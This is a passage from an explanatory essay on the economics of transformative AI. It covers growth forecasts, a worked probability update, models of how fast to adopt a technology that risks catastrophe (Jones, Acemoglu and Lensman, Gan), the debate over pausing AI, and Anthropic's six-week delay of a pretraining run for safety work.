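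In the "moderate" scenario, AI can do coding tasks that take a person five days, run partly independent research laboratories and write good novels, while robots do simple household jobs. In the "rapid" scenario, AI outperforms all humans at many tasks and can run a company as a competent chief executive would, and robots do nearly all household and factory work faster than people. The economists gave the moderate scenario a 47% probability and the rapid one 14%. The total of 61% was close to the totals for the AI specialists (62%), the public (59%) and the superforecasters (55%).

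So the groups hardly disagreed about capability. The economists didn't expect it to make much difference to growth, though.

| Economists' median forecast for the United States in 2050 | Overall | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Annual growth | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Size of the economy | $43.7 trillion | $54.7 trillion |
| Adults with a job or looking for one | 58% | 55% |

An extra percentage point of growth is worth having, since it would make the economy 25% larger by 2050. But it would only raise growth to the American rate of the 1990s, far below the 30% a year that Davidson called explosive. The economists mentioned slow adoption, an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of power and chips as things that could hold growth back. They expected AI to have larger effects on how people live and who benefits than on growth. In the rapid scenario, they thought AI would account for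 about half of the fall in the share of adults in the labour force, or roughly 10 million jobs, and that the richest tenth of Americans would own 80% of the country's wealth.

The survey also gives an idea of where the economists' uncertainty lies. Telling the median economist that AI progress would certainly be rapid would raise the growth forecast by one percentage point. But even supposing rapid progress, the economists' 80% range for growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7%, a spread of six points. Learning how capable AI will be would therefore leave most of their uncertainty about growth in place. (This is only a rough comparison, as it measures how unsure they are and not how much they disagree with one another.)

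These forecasts deserve weight because economists know a great deal about the obstacles that slow the adoption of new technology, and no rich country has sustained double-digit growth. But the economists had to imagine machines that could run companies and do nearly all factory work. Nothing comparable has happened, so they may have relied on familiar growth rates. The wide range of their answers suggests that many of them found such machines hard to imagine. The survey is good evidence that capable machines wouldn't automatically transform the economy, but weaker evidence about how much growth such machines would bring.

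Part of the moderate scenario may also arrive early. The longest time horizon METR has measured is 27 hours. If succeeding half the time is enough, that is about two months of growth short of a 40-hour week. This doesn't suggest that robots able to find their way around any home will arrive early too.

### When speed is the danger

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. They worry less about any one invention than about many arriving at once while governments still make decisions at the usual speed.

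The history of nuclear weapons shows why the speed of progress might matter. Governments took 23 years after Hiroshima to agree on a treaty against the spread of these weapons. If technology had moved ten times as fast and diplomacy had not, the world would have seen 230 years' worth of invention before the treaty. If the Cuban missile crisis had unfolded ten times as fast, Kennedy and Khrushchev would have had about 31 hours to resolve it instead of thirteen days.

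AI could help institutions move faster too, by drafting laws, checking whether countries keep their promises or advising negotiators. But elections come at fixed intervals, courts have to hear both sides, and people need time to decide whom to trust. Some of the delay is also deliberate, to give opponents a chance to point out mistakes. So faster progress should usually raise the estimated danger, even for someone who thinks each new technology is harmless when people have time to get used to it.

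Slow diffusion is a reason to worry less about dangers that require many employers to adopt AI, such as mass unemployment, but not about dangers that require very few adopters. Suppose AI could make every firm 20% more productive, but only 2% of firms use it fully. The economy gains 0.4%, which hardly anyone would notice. Now suppose that 1,000 groups want to shut down a country's power grid, that 2% of them learn to use AI for this, and that each of those 20 groups has an independent 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 64%.

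Slow diffusion can even make such attacks worse. An attacker needs one good model, while defenders have to update millions of machines, and open-source maintainers are already far behind on repairs. Narayanan and Kapoor's partial answer is to make society more resilient so that attacks do less damage. The joint statement also recommends spreading AI to defenders. Physical obstacles help too, since someone making a biological weapon still needs a laboratory and the skill to use it. Slow diffusion gives the least protection in hacking, where software is nearly all an attacker needs, and in AI research itself, where a handful of companies could automate their work before AI had spread much elsewhere.

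Evidence that people are adopting AI slowly should therefore lower the benefits we expect by a given date more than it lowers the danger.

### A worked update

One calculation can combine the different kinds of evidence. Suppose someone sees three possibilities for what AI will have done by 2050. It might turn out "ordinary", at most about as important as electricity. It might transform the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution and stay manageable. Or it might transform the world and cause a catastrophe that people can't undo. This person starts with probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, which keeps the three-to-one ratio of good to bad from the earlier table of 100 futures.

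They then make four observations over a year, each resembling something that happened in 2026. The table gives the chance of each observation under each possibility, given the observations above it. All the figures are illustrative.

| Observation | Ordinary | Transforming and manageable | Transforming and dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a hard new benchmark within a year | 60% | 90% | 90% |
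| The time horizon doubles every four months or faster | 45% | 65% | 75% |
| Productivity growth stays flat | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| An AI-assisted attack shuts down a major public service | 40% | 50% | 80% |

Solved benchmarks are common even in an ordinary future, because test results often improve before the technology is widely used. Flat productivity is likely in all three columns, since a technology that transforms the world by 2050 may have added little to output by 2026, just as electricity added little in its early decades. The attack is more useful for distinguishing the last column from the other two than for distinguishing an ordinary future from a transforming one.

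To update, the person multiplies each current probability by the figure in that column and rescales the three results so they add up to 100%. For the benchmark, 80% × 60% is 48%, 15% × 90% is 13.5%, and 5% × 90% is 4.5%. These add up to 66%, and dividing each by 66% gives the second row below. The remaining observations work the same way.

| | Ordinary | Transforming and manageable | Transforming and dangerous |
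|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| After the benchmark | 73% | 20% | 7% |
| After the time horizon | 64% | 26% | 10% |
| After flat productivity | 70% | 22% | 8% |
| After the attack | 61% | 24% | 15% |

The chance of a transformation has risen from 20% to 39%, while the chance of a dangerous one has tripled. A year without such an attack would also have been evidence, and would have made the last row 77%, 20% and 3%.

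The time-horizon figures already take the benchmark into account, because the same model improvements contribute to both results. Someone who hadn't heard about the benchmark might give the fast doubling probabilities of 30%, 60% and 70%. Using those figures in the table would count part of the evidence twice and bring the chance of a transformation to 47%.

A reader who agrees with Witkin that METR's graph shows almost nothing can set the time-horizon figure in the ordinary column to 65%, which makes fast doubling as likely there as in a manageable transformation. The final chance of a transformation then falls from 39% to 31%. Most of the dispute over the graph is about that one figure, but the starting probabilities affect the result much more. Someone who began with a two-thirds chance of transformation, as Karnofsky did for 2100, and the same ratio of good to bad would finish at 84%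 after the same year of evidence.

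## How fast to adopt a technology that promises growth and threatens disaster

Someone who has estimated the probabilities of a good and a bad transformation still has to decide how fast society should adopt the technology. Economists have modeled a technology that raises growth but may also cause a disaster, and in these models a bigger benefit sometimes justifies slower adoption.

### Jones's stopping rule

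In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones assumes that an AI able to raise living standards enormously is also the kind most likely to threaten human survival, as in the argument from power. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption per person grow by g a year, and each year of using it carries a chance d of human extinction. Society chooses how many years to use it. If people survive that long, they stop using AI and keep the living standard they have reached.

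An extra year of use makes everyone richer by g, but it also puts everyone's life at risk. Society should therefore carry on until

d × v = g,

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for Americans today, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. As people get richer, v rises. They have more to lose, and another dollar matters less to them.

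Suppose g is 10% and d is 1%. People should stop when v reaches 10, and how long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and v rises by the natural logarithm of the factor by which consumption grows. For v to rise from 6 to 10, consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years. The chance of surviving those years is e^(−0.01 × 40), or 67%, so society should accept about a one-in-three chance of extinction.

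With a curvature of 2, each doubling of consumption adds half as much wellbeing as the one before. In that case v = 7c − 1, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's, so v reaches 10 when people are 57% richer than today.

| Curvature of utility | Years of use if d is 1% | Total chance of extinction | Years of use if d is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4% | 0 |
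| 3 | 2.4 | 2% | 0 |

The last column is all zeros because the 2% yearly risk times 6 is 12%, which is more than the 10% growth. If the yearly risk is above 1.67%, people shouldn't use the technology at all, but under logarithmic utility a slightly lower risk can justify using it for decades. Jones calls his two risk figures "completely made up" and chose them to show how the tradeoff works, so it would be a mistake to quote the 33% as an estimate.

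The rule's answer also depends on how much a person consumes. Under logarithmic utility, someone who consumes a tenth as much as the average American has a v of about 3.7, and would want to use AI even at a yearly extinction risk of 2%. The average American would refuse at that risk. They can't both get the choice they prefer, because using AI would expose both of them to the same risk of extinction.

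### What longer lives change

When the curvature of utility is 2, even infinite wealth justifies surprisingly little risk, because wellbeing has a ceiling. On Jones's scale, the average American is already at 6 out of a possible 7, so a one-off gamble on infinite wealth would be worth taking only if the chance of extinction were at most 1 in 7. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually deliver much of the same gain, which cuts the acceptable risk to 7.1%. Under logarithmic utility, wellbeing has no ceiling, and any risk short of certain extinction would be acceptable in exchange for infinite wealth. Jones finds this implication unappealing, which seems right.

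Longer lives don't run into this ceiling. In a second version of the model, society decides once whether to adopt AI, and the whole risk comes at once. If AI raises growth to 10% but doesn't affect health, the highest acceptable risk at a curvature of 2 is 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live to 200 instead of 100, it is 29%. Most of that 29% comes from the way Jones discounts the future, at 1% a year plus the death rate. Halving a death rate of 1% lowers the total from 2% to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more. People could then take a 25% risk of losing that future and be as well off, on average, as they were without AI.

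Caring more about future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. When Jones lowers the discount rate in the case of infinite wealth, the acceptable risk falls to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives but rises to 91% if it does, because future generations live longer too. Few people would accept a 91% risk. One reason is that, in the model, a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and Jones grants that many people see extinction as worse.

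The 29% and 91% figures also assume a choice between adopting AI now and never adopting it. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until the risk is lower, in which case people who wait still get the longer lives but get them later.

### The price of a year's delay

Delay does harm. About 60 million people die every year. If AI would halve the death rate as soon as people adopted it, about 30 million more people would die for each year of waiting. Amodei told Big Technology that his father died of an illness that became treatable a few years later (*The Making Of Dario Amodei*, 2025), which gives him a personal reason to take delay seriously. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, warn in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that slowing AI could delay new cures and abundant robotic labour, though they still want governments to prepare for a slowdown.

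But extinction would kill about 8 billion people. Thirty million is a little under 0.4% of that, so a year's delay saves lives on balance if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. This calculation counts only people alive now, and it overstates the benefit of speed, because no cure reaches everyone at once.

Jones's formula, which also counts lost growth and future people, gives a similar answer. Suppose AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate, and the initial risk is small. Delaying adoption by a year is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least about two-thirds of a percentage point at a curvature of 2, or a little over one point under logarithmic utility. Curvature matters much less here than it did in the choice between AI and no AI.

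People who disagree about whether AI is worth a 5% or a 50% risk can therefore still agree that it is worth waiting a year if that makes AI a few percentage points safer. An extension of Jones's model on the Effective Altruism Forum, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, looked at pauses directly. Its code at first missed some of the best choices. After a correction in August 2025, the model showed that pausing was optimal in some cases.

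A pause would also sacrifice fewer benefits if people could keep using existing AI. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that existing systems could drive years of innovation and growth even if nobody built better ones. This is consistent with the fact that people use AI for much less than it can do, but the argument is less convincing for cures that need more capable AI than today's.

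All this assumes that waiting makes AI safer. Waiting could give people time to find out whether the technology is dangerous, or to work out how to prevent the danger.

### Why a better technology can call for slower adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study how waiting can help people learn whether a new technology is dangerous. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, some sectors that adopted it won't be able to switch back, and the damage in those sectors grows as the technology gets better. Every year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming, so they should let the technology into more sectors, starting with those where it could do the least harm.

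In their example, people initially put the chance that the technology is disastrous at 20%, and a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. Half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it, and the damage would be between one and five times what they produce. The old technology improves by 2% a year. The table applies their formula to two versions of the new technology.

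| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still coming | Best share of sectors to adopt, if the technology improves by 2.6% a year | Best share, if it improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

People should adopt the better technology more slowly for most of this period, partly because permanent damage from a faster-improving technology also grows faster. If people discount the future by 4% a year, permanent damage that grows by 2.6% a year is as bad as 71 years of today's damage, and damage that grows by 3.8% a year is as bad as 500 years of it. The benefits also grow faster, but they come mostly in the distant future, so people lose little by starting late. However, the better technology has a small lead after 20 years, because its advantage over the old one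 builds up sooner.

The result holds only if the damage is larger than what the technology produces, grows with the technology's power, and is partly irreversible. If the damage is smaller than the output, the result reverses and people should adopt a better technology faster. Acemoglu and Lensman add that faster adoption can also be right if regulators can prevent misuse. There might therefore be reason to wait before adopting AI that helps people break into power stations, but not AI that writes bad advertisements.

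The long timetable depends heavily on how long a disaster would take to become apparent. If that took two years on average instead of 20, then under the same formula every sector could adopt the 2.6% technology in under twelve years. So the example is not a good reason to spread the adoption of AI over half a century.

Unregulated firms in the model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy is to tax its use. Another is to let firms use it freely where it can do little harm and keep it out of the most dangerous sectors until people know more.

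### When people learn by using it

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn just as much from a year without a disaster whether one firm uses the technology or every firm does. This simplification is convenient but often false. Hospitals had to use the sepsis program for doctors to learn that it missed most cases. If nobody uses a technology, the absence of disasters may show very little about how dangerous it is.

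In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that decides how far to develop or spread a technology and can't undo what it has done. Some evidence comes only from going further, and some only with time, like a side effect that takes years to appear. They find that an adaptive speed limit gives the best result in the worst case, whatever the firm privately knows and however much it underrates the harm to others. The limit caps how far the firm can go in each period, and the regulator moves the cap as evidence comes in.

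A firm that stands to gain more from a technology than society does will usually want to adopt it faster than society would like, and the cap prevents that. If the firm goes slower than the cap allows, it probably has a reason to worry, and society benefits from its caution. This answers the objection that we can only learn about a technology by using it, as long as some warning comes before the harm.

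Another way to keep learning is to let firms proceed and make them pay for any harm. Gans finds in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* that this liability often works better than restrictions in advance. It is a good solution for a faulty medical program but does much less for a catastrophe, because no company could pay for the damage and nobody could sue after an extinction.

### When rivals won't wait

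Jones's model and the adoption model both assume that one decision-maker chooses for everybody. But a country that stops using AI while its rival carries on loses the growth and still faces much of the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives this as one reason why a complete pause would be "infeasible and undesirable". He also cites AI's benefits and his belief that people can build it safely.

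In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that Amodei should say whether he would want a pause that included every country. That's a fair request, because fear of rivals is a reason not to pause alone but no reason to reject a pause that rivals join.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) works out what a country with a limited lead could achieve. An AI company in his model divides its computing power among serving customers, making AI more capable, and making it safer. The regulator wants to cap the monthly chance of catastrophe, but can't let any stage of development slip by more than 12 months in case a rival takes the lead.

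At full speed, development takes 18 months, so the company has at most 30 months. By the end, the monthly danger without any protection would be 57 times the cap, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. In Gan's central case, each halving takes 2.9 months if all the company's computing power goes into safety, so the company needs at least 17 months. If safety research is half as productive, it needs at least 34 months, and the company can't keep both promises under any policy.

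Growth in computing power reduces the harm from a late start. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, so a company that spends the first year on safety then has four times as much. It can carry out the original development plan with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for this approach to work, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the central case. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, all of it in the first two years.

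The 75% is an illustrative judgment by the AI Futures Project, and many experts would put it far lower. A lower figure would mean fewer halvings are needed, but Gan points out that nobody has measured how long a halving takes. *The Economics of p(doom)* concludes from a range of scenarios that society spends alarmingly little on AI safety. If Gan is right, the best early use of additional funding may be to measure how much it improves safety.

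### Six weeks at Anthropic

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, or how well it acts as people intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the delay could last longer if the work wasn't good enough by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

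Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The two figures are compatible because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can presumably start the later run with better methods and make up most of the lost time.

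Slowing the research itself would have more effect. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make future models more capable. Lifland compares this with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks for nearly all office work |
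| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months for AI research; 3.5 to 5 months for nearly all office work |

These estimates come from the AI Futures Project's own model and have wide ranges. Lifland thinks even the longest wait is far too short. He expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so he wants the United States to pause research and negotiate a joint slowdown.

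By the earlier calculation, with a curvature of 2, a delay of two or three days is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 1 in 20,000. If AI's benefits really did arrive six weeks late, the required reduction would be about 1 in 1,300. Those reductions are small, but postponing a danger by three days doesn't by itself reduce it. The delay is worthwhile only if it lets people working on security and alignment achieve something they otherwise wouldn't have achieved in time.

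Outsiders will find that hard to judge. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check when training starts. Anthropic had mentioned the delay in a securities filing on October 26, a month before Amodei presented it as a safety measure. The filing is decent evidence that the delay is real, since false statements to investors carry legal risk, but it doesn't show that the model will be safer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that slowdowns need to be predictable and verifiable across all the leading companies, and that companies must use the extra time to add serious controls.
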